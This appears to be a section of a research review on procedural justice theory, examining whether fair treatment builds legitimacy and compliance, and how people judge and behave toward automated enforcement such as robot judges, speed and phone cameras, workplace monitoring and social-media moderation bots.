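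So crime fell without any measured rise in legitimacy. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the theory's account of how fair policing works. An earlier review by Mazerolle and others, which Walters and Bolger describe, similarly found that compliance and cooperation improved across police programmes while legitimacy did not.

The theory's defenders can reply that trained officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of police time on their streets, so residents still met plenty of untrained ones, and that the trial was too small to detect a weak effect on legitimacy reliably. The crime result is also uncertain. Police record crimes when they make arrests, so fewer arrests could by themselves mean fewer recorded crimes, although crime also fell in Cambridge, where officers on both kinds of street made few arrests. Residents' calls to the police about crime,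 which depend less on what officers choose to record, fell by a statistically insignificant 9 per cent. The 14 per cent difference in recorded crime shrank to an insignificant 10 per cent in the six months after the trial. The trained officers were also told to build trust, while the others were told only to reduce crime, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the instructions.

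### What people have in mind when they answer

Field trials are expensive, so many researchers ask people to read a short story, or vignette, about a police encounter and say how they would react. Varying one detail at a time can in principle isolate its effect. A review led by Amy Nivette found that vignettes combining several elements of fair treatment shift attitudes fairly consistently, while vignettes that change a single element, such as voice, give mixed results. The review recommended using intermediate levels of treatment because many experiments compare only the extremes. Comparing a very respectful officer with an abusive one may reveal little about the effects of ordinary differences in politeness.

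*Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), by Nivette and Isabelle van der Vegt, tested the method on a representative sample of 2,003 American adults. Each read one of twelve versions of a traffic stop. Better treatment was associated with greater legitimacy but not with compliance, whereas in the hot-spot trial legitimacy itself had not changed.

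The experiment also included placebo questions, which ask about features of the scene that the treatment should not affect. For example, if readers of the polite version also imagine a safer neighbourhood, the neighbourhood may explain their answers, and the experiment has not isolated the effect of politeness. The answers to these questions and respondents' explanations in their own words revealed several problems that weaken any causal conclusion.

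The pair repeated the experiment with a representative Dutch sample in *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026), using answers collected in June 2024. Fair treatment was again associated with greater legitimacy in that encounter, but the placebo questions showed that the treatment was not the only cause. Many respondents said they would trust and obey the officer because of general social norms, not because of anything the officer did. This complicates forecasting, because people who obey out of habit or a general respect for police will appear in a survey as supporters of the authority, and fairer treatment will not make them obey more.

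Krisztián Pósch's doctoral thesis, *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, gives the theory more support. In online experiments with British and American participants, fair treatment raised legitimacy. A felt duty to obey then affected compliance with the law, while believing that the police shared one's values affected willingness to cooperate with them. An enforcer that wants people to report offences may therefore need a different kind of legitimacy from one that only wants drivers to slow down.

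### Separating legitimacy from incentives

Outside the laboratory, legitimate authorities are often also powerful, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to their legitimacy or their power. In a game, researchers can fix the payoffs to help separate the two.

Many people follow rules even when there is almost no authority to enforce them. *Why people follow rules* reports experiments in which a rule required participants to wait at a simulated red light, though waiting cost them money. With no penalty, nobody watching and nobody harmed by a violation, 55 per cent still waited. When violations harmed others, the figure rose by about 7 percentage points, and adding strong penalties as well raised it to 78 per cent. Much of *m* may therefore be a general readiness to follow rules that does not depend on fair treatment by an enforcer.

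Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, looked for the part that an authority does earn. Their game has three stages:

1. Players in the role of citizens decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits the group.
2. Another player, the authority, sees the contributions and may pick out one citizen for punishment.
3. The citizens whom the authority did not pick choose whether to help it, hinder it or stay out of the way.

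The last stage measures legitimacy by what people do instead of what they say. These citizens are not the target of the punishment, so they don't need to help to escape it. The researchers varied whether the authority's income came from a fixed salary or from the penalties it collected, and how much citizens could see of its decisions.

When citizens could see what the authority was doing, they were more willing to help a salaried authority than one that profited from penalties, even after the researchers accounted for the citizens' own material incentives. When citizens could see less, support fell for the salaried authority but not for the one that profited from penalties. A fixed salary seems to have increased support only when people could check how the authority used its power.

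The experiment is good evidence that institutional arrangements can change how people treat an authority without changing what those people stand to gain. But it measures support for punishing others, so showing that legitimacy makes people obey would require separate evidence. A person might support punishing free riders while still contributing too little.

### What carries over to a machine

According to the theory, fair treatment matters because people take it as a sign that their community values them. Police officers represent a community to which the driver also belongs, so an officer's courtesy or rudeness affects whether the driver feels included. People who feel included are then more inclined to adopt the group's rules as their own. A camera does not belong to the community, so if this account is right, a machine that follows a perfectly fair procedure should still gain less legitimacy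 from it than an officer would.

In Pósch's experiments, fair treatment affected legitimacy through people's sense of personal power, not through their identification with the group. A driver can gain some power over an automated decision by seeing the photograph, correcting a mistake or getting a real answer to an appeal, all without dealing with an officer in person. If this explanation is right, automated enforcement would lose most of the benefit of fair treatment only if it left people unable to do anything about a decision. But these were online experiments about police, and it is a guess that power works the same way when no officer is involved.

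Other findings depend less on whether a person or a machine enforces the rules. Dickson and colleagues observed suspicion of authorities that profit from their penalties, and people could be just as suspicious of a council that funds itself from camera fines. The general readiness to follow rules should also survive automation, at least at first, because it never depended on an officer's manner. And where a machine acts for an existing authority, people probably extend to it some of the trust or distrust they have built up over a lifetime. For example, West Belfast residents who rejected the Royal Ulster Constabulary would probably have objected to its speed cameras too.

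The effect sizes are harder to transfer to AI enforcement. Most of the estimates come from encounters where an officer could respond to what a person said, and even there the effect along the full path from perceived fairness to compliance was small. Forecasting a larger effect from a politely worded penalty notice would require direct evidence from people penalised by machines.

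## How people judge a machine enforcer compared with a human one

People may resent a fine more when software catches them than when an officer does, because software usually can't take an explanation into account, make an exception or be courteous, and it may miss circumstances that a person would notice. They may also resent it less, because software applies the same standard to everyone, doesn't get angry and gains nothing from a penalty. Software can reproduce prejudices in the records it was trained on, but people who have met prejudiced officers may still think it safer.

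Most experiments comparing machine and human enforcers measure opinions, usually about an imaginary case. Some measure intentions, such as whether a worker would quit, and only a few record what people do. Attempts to repeat Falk and Kosfeld's experiment showed that resentment doesn't always lead to action, so a low opinion of a machine enforcer may not lead people to break more rules.

### Robot judges

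Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans what they thought of a legal decision against a man. Depending on the version, he lost a claim for a $2,500 camera, was refused bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing. In the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants also learned either that anyone could follow the reasoning in a flowchart or that it was too complex to explain simply.

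Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. The gap did not differ significantly between the three cases, although one concerned a camera and another concerned up to ten extra years in prison. The gap was 0.58 points in a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case.

In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision by 0.30. Together these almost exactly offset the gap, so participants thought an algorithm with both was about as fair as a human judge with neither. But both changes raised ratings of human judges by about as much, so a human judge with both was still rated fairer than an algorithm with both.

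How much these remedies can achieve therefore depends on what the software replaces. Drivers stopped at the roadside can already explain themselves, so a hearing for drivers fined by camera would only match what they had before. A clerk who mails parking fines based on a photograph offers no hearing, and software that offered one could seem just as fair as the clerk.

Chen and colleagues also examined which beliefs might explain the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of it and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 per cent. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about his chance to voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. Participants had read that the decision-maker, human or algorithm, was highly competent, but many seem to have discounted this for the algorithm. These figures assume that no unmeasured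 attitude shaped both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which the researchers could not check. If the percentages are roughly right, good evidence of accuracy would improve opinions more than a warmer tone would.

### Reasons, appeals and human involvement

Explanations may improve the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 Germans for their opinions of decisions about refugee transfers, nursery places and university admissions. Some participants saw only the outcome, while others also saw a reason, which ranged from a bare statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations to an explanation of how the rules applied to that applicant. Individual explanations raised perceived fairness more for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases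 effectively closed the gap. This suggests that a driver's penalty notice should name the offence and explain what the software detected in that driver's case.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) compared several remedies. They gave 1,919 American job seekers eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems and randomly varied the features of each system. These stated choices are closer to intentions than to behavior.

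| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Involving a human in the decision | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

People valued the right to a human review about equally whether a system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues infer that applicants may value such rights partly for their own sake, though the descriptions did not include how often a review succeeded. People may therefore still care about appeals after an enforcer makes its software more accurate.

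Job seekers also valued human involvement when software screened all the applicants and a human chose only among those who passed. No human looked at the applications that the software rejected, yet this arrangement raised the chance of choosing a system by 25.7 points, compared with 28.7 points when software only advised the human who decided. This is troubling because people may give an enforcer considerable credit for human involvement that would do little for them.

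### Officers and phone-detection cameras

The most direct comparison of human and automated enforcement concerns phone use while driving. In Australia in 2022, camera detection led to 312,945 fines for this offence, and police officers issued 49,397. For *Camera or cop*, Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 Queensland police officers and surveyed 292 drivers, who imagined being fined by an officer and by a camera system.

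Drivers thought a police officer would be fairer than a camera (4.12 against 3.87 on a five-point scale). They also expected an officer to listen better and to show more respect and politeness, and were more confident that an officer would decide correctly. The differences were small to moderate, and the average driver still thought the camera reasonably fair. These are opinions about an imagined event, since the sample reported only nine actual fines for phone use, six from police and three from cameras.

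Drivers expected the officer to listen better, but their expectations of having a chance to express their views did not differ significantly between the officer and the camera. They may have assumed they could write to the camera office but doubted anyone there would pay attention. If so, adding another appeal form would do little unless the replies showed that somebody had read what the driver wrote.

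The interviews suggest that drivers may overestimate how much an officer's attention would help them. Officers said they routinely asked whether there was an emergency, and some noted that a camera can't do this. But several also said that phone use counted as a life-or-death offence, for which police policy ruled out warnings. A few described some discretion, for instance with a driver checking a map in heavy traffic. Most drivers would get the same fine from an officer as from a camera, so any advantage in fairness would have to come from the roadside conversation itself.

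### Being watched by software

Workplaces and universities also use software to monitor people, and researchers have been able to record some of people's conduct in these settings. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments.

| Participants | Situation | Measure | Watched by software | Watched by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
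| 107 | Recalled being monitored by each | Intention: wish to resist (1–7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| 157 | Thought up theme-park attractions on a video call | Conduct: criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| | | Conduct: ideas produced | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| 117 | Same task, with more closely matched conditions | Conduct: criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| | | Conduct: ideas produced | 6.18 | 7.74 |
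| 814 | Imagined a call-centre job with monitoring to evaluate staff | Intention: to quit (1–7) | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| | Same job, with monitoring only to help staff improve | Intention: to quit (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.55 |

The "AI" in the video calls was only an account with that label, and everyone received the same message that they were not producing enough ideas. In the 157-person experiment, the human monitor joined the online room and spoke, while the AI account was there throughout and sent text. The next experiment removed those differences and still found more criticism and fewer ideas under the AI label.

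Schlund and Zitek argue that people feel less free when software monitors them because they expect it to misread them. People tend to overestimate how well other humans understand their intentions, but assume that an algorithm judges behaviour out of context. One student whose exams were monitored by software described trying to sit like a mannequin. Participants reported less autonomy under software monitoring, and this statistically explained the extra criticism. It did not explain the drop in ideas, which could have come from stress or distraction instead of resistance. Participants had no rule to break, so the experiments measured complaints and reduced output, not noncompliance.

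Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found the opposite preference in five experiments with 3,499 people. In the first, 117 students chose whether an app tracking them during a test they were about to take would use only an algorithm or also a human analyst. About 79 per cent chose the algorithm alone. The students expected to live with their choice, so this experiment measured behaviour, while the others measured attitudes and intentions. In one of those, 215 business students said they were more likely to accept a job where an algorithm, rather than a person, analysed data from a badge that tracked their social interactions (3.54 against 2.66 on a seven-point scale). Raveendhran and Fast explain the preference by saying that people fear another person's judgement and feel freer without it. But in a follow-up, people liked a job with no monitoring better than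 one with either kind of tracking.

The purpose of monitoring does not seem to explain why these results differ. In Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment, intention to quit was slightly greater under software, but the difference could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the monitoring was only for staff development. Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose, in an experiment with 1,101 employed adults, and found that people accepted the algorithm more readily even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions.

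A better explanation may be that people have two worries, being embarrassed and being misjudged. Someone whose badge records whom they talk to could be embarrassed if a colleague sees the data. Someone told that their work is inadequate is more likely to worry that the judge missed something. Software reduces the embarrassment but increases the fear of being misjudged. None of these experiments varied the two worries separately, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, the same driver could prefer software to look through photographs taken inside the car and a person to decide whether the object in their hand was a phone.

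### When people prefer the machine

People seem most likely to prefer software when they distrust the human alternative. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), participants read about companies that appointed either an AI system or a human to make sure the business followed ethical rules, such as rules on forced labour. Participants were more willing to buy from a sportswear company when the AI had the job (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). In a study about a bank, they suspected the AI of ulterior motives less than they suspected the human.

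The human in several of these studies was an executive at a company that tied executive pay to profit, so the comparison favoured the AI. Participants were customers judging how a company policed itself, and faced no penalty themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues expected the AI's advantage in purchase intentions to disappear when they told some participants that the AI or executive had previously put money before ethics. The advantage stayed about the same size, so suspicion of human motives may not fully explain it.

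Their final study asked 302 people whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). Answers averaged 47 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34 when it was to decide what the rules should be. People therefore had only a slight preference for a human to enforce settled rules. A speed limit is much closer to a settled rule than a platform's ban on "harassment", which somebody has to interpret in each case.

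People can still suspect the motives of the organisation that owns the software, even though the software has none of its own. For example, some Queensland police officers worried that drivers would see phone-detection cameras as a way to raise revenue.

Awareness of biased policing may also change the comparison. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, asked 642 British residents what they thought of police decisions based either on an officer's expertise or on an algorithm. People trusted the algorithm much less than the officer to decide whether to send extra police to a high-crime area, but trusted both equally to decide whether to stop and search a suspicious man. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public is more open to a machine in stop and search because it knows about the racial disparities there, but the experiment did not test this.

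Susan Miller and Lael Keiser's 2021 survey experiment on traffic enforcement in the United States provides more direct evidence on this idea. Black respondents were more favourable to automated cameras, relative to police officers, when the police force lacked Black officers. This finding is also about opinions, but it is a reason not to base forecasts on a population's average rating. Drivers who expect discrimination from the police could be relieved to have a camera instead, even if drivers who expect courtesy would see the change as a loss.

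The stakes of a decision are a less reliable guide to how people will judge a machine compared with a human. Hobson and colleagues thought that people might want a human to make decisions affecting a whole neighbourhood because these seemed more serious. But in the robot-judge experiments, the gap between how people judged humans and machines was no clearer for a prison sentence than for a refund.

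### Lying to a machine

Some enforcement depends on what people report about themselves, such as their age, their income or who was driving. The best evidence on this comes from a behavioral experiment in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), in which Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal had people toss a coin in private and report the results for money, either to a person or to a machine. The researchers couldn't check individual reports, but they could estimate cheating from how far the reported results exceeded what chance would produce. People cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine, and giving the machine human features made no difference.

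People were especially reluctant to report suspiciously lucky results to a human listener. This suggests they cared how they looked to that person even though they could not be caught. In the model of individual choice, this concern is another deterrent to cheating, separate from the fine and the sense of obligation to obey. Replacing a human interviewer with an online form could remove this deterrent without changing anyone's view of the rule.

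Later work suggests that a machine's design may matter after all. Christian Biener and Aline Waeber (2024) found that people reporting to a chatbot were less honest when they used an online form than when they had a natural conversation. In conversation, they were about as honest with the chatbot as with a human.

Cohn and colleagues also let people choose whether to report to a person or a machine, and the more dishonest ones tended to choose the machine. A shop or agency that offers both a staffed desk and an automated one should therefore expect more cheating at the automated desk, even if everyone who cheats there would also have cheated at the staffed one. Comparing cheating rates at the two desks would then overstate how much cheating automation causes.

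## Whether perceived fairness predicts behaviour under automated enforcement

People's opinions of an automated enforcer are useful for forecasting only if they predict what people later do. Social media platforms are a good place to test this because they record the violations they catch and can survey the people who committed them. Researchers studying roads and workplaces have mostly had to ask people how they behave or intend to behave.

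### Rule-breakers on Twitter

The clearest test comes from Twitter, now X. For *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (2022), Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues surveyed users in mainly English-speaking countries who had recently broken the site's rules on hateful conduct, abuse, or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. Twitter had made each of them delete the offending tweet before they could use the site again. Twitter showed the survey invitation to 186,405 people, of whom 10,487 (5.6 per cent) started and 6,385 finished.

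Respondents said how far they agreed that the process had been fair. They also rated seven statements about it, including that Twitter had explained its decision, considered their point of view and treated them with respect. Most rated the process poorly, and the seven ratings averaged about 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Twitter then supplied records of each respondent's violations for the six months before the survey and the 90 days after it. 22 per cent of respondents broke a rule again in those 90 days.

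People who thought the process was fair were only slightly less likely to reoffend. The standardised coefficient for fairness (the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation) is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram of the same model. The coefficient for the number of earlier violations is 0.13. Agreement with Twitter's decision had no direct link with reoffending once the model included fairness, as procedural justice theory would predict.

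The model explained 64 per cent of the differences in perceived fairness, a figure that is high partly because the predictors were answers to similar questions in the same survey. It explained only 3 per cent of the differences in reoffending, so even together, perceived fairness and past violations were weak predictors of who would offend again.

Katsaros and colleagues do not report how many of the tweets were found by software, or how often a person made the final decision. They also did not ask users whether they thought a human or a machine had judged them. The study therefore can't show whether fairness matters more or less when software decides. Twitter paid for most of the research, and two of the four authors were advising the company under contract.

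### Turning the coefficient into a prediction

A standardised coefficient is easy to convert into percentage points when the outcome is a yes or a no. The standard deviation of such an outcome depends only on how common it is. If a share *s* of people reoffend, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)), which for 22 per cent is √(0.22 × 0.78), or about 0.41. Multiplying this by the coefficient gives the predicted change for a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived fairness:

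- with the coefficient in the text, −0.05 × 0.41 = −0.021, a fall of about two percentage points;
- with the coefficient in the diagram, −0.07 × 0.41 = −0.029, a fall of about three.

Among people who rate the process one standard deviation fairer than average, 19 or 20 per cent should reoffend instead of 22. In the paper's appendix, each extra point on the combined scale of seven statements goes with a fall of 0.028 in the chance of reoffending. One standard deviation on that scale is 1.04 points, which again gives a fall of 0.029.

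This difference is between people who already held different opinions, so it doesn't show that reoffending would fall if Twitter treated everyone better. A full standard deviation would also be a large improvement in perceived fairness. In the hot-spot policing trial, a 40-hour course for officers did not significantly change how fair residents thought the police were.

The coefficient is also of little use for predicting which individuals will break the rules. Someone one standard deviation below average on perceived fairness has roughly a 25 per cent chance of a recorded violation in the next 90 days, against 19 per cent for someone one standard deviation above. About three-quarters of people at the lower level would therefore have no recorded violation in that period. Past violations are a better predictor, at about five percentage points per standard deviation, and a platform already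 has those records.

A coefficient from one setting can mislead in another, because the same number implies a very different change when violations are rarer.

| Share who break the rule | Standard deviation | Predicted fall at −0.05 | Predicted fall at −0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 22% | 0.41 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 0.22 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
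| 1% | 0.10 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

The fall is 5 to 7 per cent of all violations in the first row and 50 to 70 per cent in the last. It is implausible that a somewhat fairer penalty notice would prevent most phone use on a road where one driver in a hundred holds a phone. A forecaster using the Twitter result would do better to apply the proportional change, a fall of roughly a tenth, though even that assumes that drivers resemble people who post abuse.

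The Twitter coefficients are close to the indirect effect of about 0.07 implied by Walters and Bolger's pooled studies, which were mostly of policing. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the Twitter study used records of later conduct, while many of the pooled studies relied on self-reports.

### Fairness or information?

Two earlier studies on Facebook, which Katsaros and colleagues cite as causal evidence, also found that users who thought the removal of their post was fair were less likely to break the rules later. In the second study, a randomly chosen group of these users received a message stressing the fairness of Facebook's procedures and later posted less violating content than a group that received no message.

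Random assignment rules out the explanation that well-behaved users already thought better of Facebook. It doesn't isolate fairness, though, because the comparison group received no message. The message might have strengthened people's sense of obligation, but it might equally have reminded them that Facebook was watching or taught them a rule they hadn't known. A second message of the same length, about the rules but not about fairness, would have helped separate these explanations.

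It is uncertain how much of the enforcement in those two studies was automated. The nearest figure is for hate speech on Facebook, where software found 97.6 per cent of 31.5 million items that the company removed. That figure comes from a report published after the studies and covers only detection.

A quarter of respondents said that Twitter had no rules about appropriate behaviour or that they weren't sure, although Twitter had notified all of them of a violation within the past month. A third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate. An explanation could stop people who didn't know the rules from reoffending without changing their opinion of Twitter.

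Agreement that "Twitter treated me with respect" had a correlation of −0.09 with reoffending, compared with −0.06 for both understanding the reason for the removal and receiving a clear explanation. Having had an opportunity to give one's point of view, which is central to the theory, had the weakest correlation, at −0.03. If information alone explained the link between perceived fairness and reoffending, the statements about explanation should have predicted reoffending best. The gaps are small, however, so they count only slightly against the information account.

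More evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, where each community's volunteer moderators can remove posts themselves or have a bot do it, with or without giving a reason. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

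That study tracked posts but not opinions. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, an overlapping team (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal but did not track their later behaviour. Those who had received an explanation thought the removal fairer (a standardised coefficient of 0.38) and were slightly more willing to post in the community again (0.09). Of the 360 people with an explanation, half thought a bot had sent it and a fifth thought a human had, but this belief made no significant difference to perceived fairness or willingness to post again. More than 40 per cent of all respondents hadn't noticed the removal until the survey invitation arrived, so its fairness could hardly have affected their behaviour before then.

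Together, the two studies suggest that explanations improve both opinions and conduct, but they do not show that the better opinions cause the better conduct. Newer research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, summarised in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), leaves the same gap. Among about 10,000 Reddit users, removal was associated with fewer later violations, and the association was stronger when users received a reason. Violations can also fall after a removal without special attention to fairness. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) reports that users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debating opinions, broke fewer rules after moderators removed a comment. In the Facebook experiment on deterrence, deleting comments roughly halved later violations, a much larger change than any of the fairness coefficients implies.

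### Do bots get better results?

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared automated and human moderation using 11.8 million removal explanations on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Bots sent 86 per cent of them. The researchers counted users as compliant if they neither cut back sharply on posting nor kept having posts removed. On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance was 0.045 higher after an explanation from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from an account shared by the moderating team.

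Zhou and colleagues suggest that users find impersonal enforcement less threatening, which would fit the experiments in which people preferred tracking by an algorithm because they feared another person's judgement. But the study did not measure how users felt, and the bots handled easier cases. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new or had too few approval points, compared with about 15 per cent of messages from personal accounts. The problem of an account being too new resolves with time, whether or not the user respects the rule.

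Bots had an advantage within each type of violation, and it was largest for harmful or illegal content, so the mix of cases doesn't explain all of it. But even within a type, moderators may set bots to catch the clear cases and handle the contested ones themselves. Repeat removals were rare in every group, so most of the difference seems to come from users who stopped posting after a human message. The result is therefore better evidence about whether users stay on Reddit than about whether they follow the rules.

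Telling people exactly what software checks for can also help them get past it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports an experiment in which Reddit users saw the relevant rules while drafting a post. AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based filtering bot, removed 34.9 per cent fewer of their posts, but human moderators removed no fewer. The researchers conjecture that some users gave up on posts that broke the rules, while others changed the wording just enough to avoid the bot and left the violation for a human to find. If so, the drop in AutoModerator's removals overstates the improvement in compliance.

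### Drivers and speed cameras

Speed cameras detect violations without human help, so drivers who judge them are more clearly judging a machine. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios asked Australian drivers how often they had exceeded the speed limit in the past month, then tested which beliefs predicted their answers, controlling for age, gender and hours of driving. The table gives standardised coefficients from the analysis for visible cameras. The results for hidden cameras were nearly the same.

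| Predictor | Speeding by 1 km/h or more | Speeding by 10 km/h or more |
|---|---|---|
| Felt obligation to obey the speeding law | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Agreement that the law reflects one's moral values | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Fairness of camera procedures | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Fairness of outcomes from cameras | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Effectiveness of cameras | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
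| Has used technology that reveals camera locations | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Drivers who accepted the law reported less speeding, and their view of the cameras did not add significantly to the prediction. This suggests that forecasters should ask people about the rule before asking about the machine that enforces it. Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios similarly conclude that respect for the law in general matters more than attitudes to a particular kind of camera.

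The result is weaker evidence against procedural justice than it appears. The theory predicts that fairness affects behaviour by making people feel obliged to obey, so an analysis that holds obligation constant removes the predicted effect. Even if seeing cameras as fair made drivers feel more obliged to obey and therefore speed less, the coefficient for fairness could still be zero. The analysis shows only that fairness has no detectable link with speeding once obligation and the other beliefs are held constant.

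The link between obligation and speeding looks several times stronger than the Twitter link, but the two are hard to compare because the drivers reported their own speeding in the same questionnaire that asked for their beliefs, and a single question measured obligation. To appear consistent, a driver who has just admitted to speeding nearly all the time may hesitate to say that obeying the limit is right. A driver who wants to look respectable may exaggerate both how often they obey the limit and how obliged they feel to obey it. Either tendency would strengthen the correlation even if belief had no effect on driving.

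Drivers who had used camera-alert technology sped by at least 1 km/h more often than other drivers, averaging 3.18 on a five-point frequency scale compared with 2.70. The gap of 0.48 shrank to about 0.24 after controlling for age, beliefs and the other factors. The remaining gap could mean that drivers speed more because alerts lower their risk of a fine, or that people who like to speed install the apps. The question also covered anyone who had ever used the technology, whether or not they had it on while speeding.

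In Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios's table, users of the technology scored lower than non-users on obligation (2.90 against 3.11), agreement with the law (2.44 against 2.75) and the perceived effectiveness of hidden cameras (2.66 against 3.18). Their abstract gives the direction correctly, but their discussion reverses it, saying that users saw the speeding law as more legitimate and hidden cameras as more effective than non-users did. Someone who reads only the discussion could wrongly conclude that people who avoid cameras support the law more than others do.

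### Surveillance at work and social scores

Surveys that follow the same people over time can at least show that one belief came before another. For *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) ran a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms. Workers who felt more closely watched by algorithms trusted the platform less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. These judgements predicted whether workers intended to comply with the surveillance, change it or resist it.

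Trust and perceived fairness fell more among workers who believed the system took their behaviour out of context. This fits Schlund and Zitek's account of why people resent monitoring software. But the study again measured intentions rather than behaviour. A crowdworker who depends on the platform for income may intend to resist and never do it, or may resist in ways that would be risky to report to a researcher.

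Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, tested whether explaining an automated score makes people more willing to follow it. In Munich, 148 people played a repeated game in groups of four. In each round, one player could send up to 10 units to another, the experimenters doubled the amount, and the second player chose how much to return. The rule was to leave both players with equal payoffs, so a player who received 20 units on top of their own 10 should return 15.

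In two versions of the game, software lowered a player's score after each unfair return, and future partners could look up the resulting grade from A to E. Players in the transparent version saw their score and the thresholds for each grade, while those in the opaque version saw only the grade. A third version had no scores, only reminders to be fair. Afterwards, everyone said how much they would return if they played again and received 20 units.

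On five-point scales, players rated the transparent system as more just than the opaque one (4.14 against 3.77) and more legitimate (3.78 against 3.50). In both versions, players who rated the system as more legitimate intended to return more. When the scoring was opaque, players who had enjoyed their experience were much more likely to call the procedure just, but this link was not significant when the scoring was transparent. Fairness ratings of an unexplained system may therefore mostly reflect how things turned out for the people rating it.

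Yet transparency also seemed to weaken the intention to comply among players who felt controlled. Players who felt more controlled intended to return less in the transparent version (a coefficient of −0.35), but there was no clear link in the opaque version (−0.04). Players felt about equally controlled in both versions, so Loefflad and colleagues suggest that seeing how the system worked made them more conscious of what it collected.

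This result concerns differences among players within each version, so it does not show that transparency reduced compliance overall, and the gains in legitimacy would tend to increase compliance. With only about 50 players per version, the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range runs from −0.56 to −0.14 for the transparent version and from −0.37 to 0.30 for the opaque version, so the true links could be the same. Still, a penalty notice that shows a driver a sharp photograph of their own lap might both prove the offence and increase resentment of the camera.

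### Why the true effect could be larger or smaller

Random error in measuring fairness makes the link between perceived fairness and behaviour on Twitter look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the coefficient by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. If the reliability were 0.7, a coefficient of −0.07 would become −0.08, and the predicted fall would rise from 2.9 to about 3.5 percentage points. Even with a very poor reliability of 0.5, the predicted fall would be only about 4 points, so correcting for random error would not make the effect large.

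Errors in measuring reoffending could matter more, because Twitter recorded only the violations it caught. If it caught half of reoffenders regardless of how fair they thought the process was, the true reoffending rate would have fallen by about six points from 44 per cent. But the catch rate may vary with perceived fairness. Users who resent the system might work harder to disguise their posts, in which case the records would understate the effect of fairness. Users who understand the rule might both rate the process as fair and know how to phrase an insult that the filter misses, in which case the records would overstate it. For example, if Twitter caught 50 per cent of reoffenders among people who felt badly treated and 38 per cent among those who felt well treated, it would record reoffending rates of 25 and 19 per cent even if the true rate in both groups was 50 per cent.

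People who leave a platform create a similar problem, since they can no longer break its rules. If those who felt unfairly treated were more likely to leave, their absence would count as compliance and make perceived fairness look less important.

The effect of selection is harder to quantify. More than nine in ten of the people who saw Twitter's invitation ignored it, and some of the worst offenders never saw it because Twitter had already suspended them. Most respondents were dissatisfied, and a correlation tends to shrink when answers are similar. But a survey may attract both the angriest and the most cooperative users, which would exaggerate the correlation. Twitter also had violation records for the people who ignored the invitation, and comparing their reoffending with that of respondents would have shown how unusual the respondents were.

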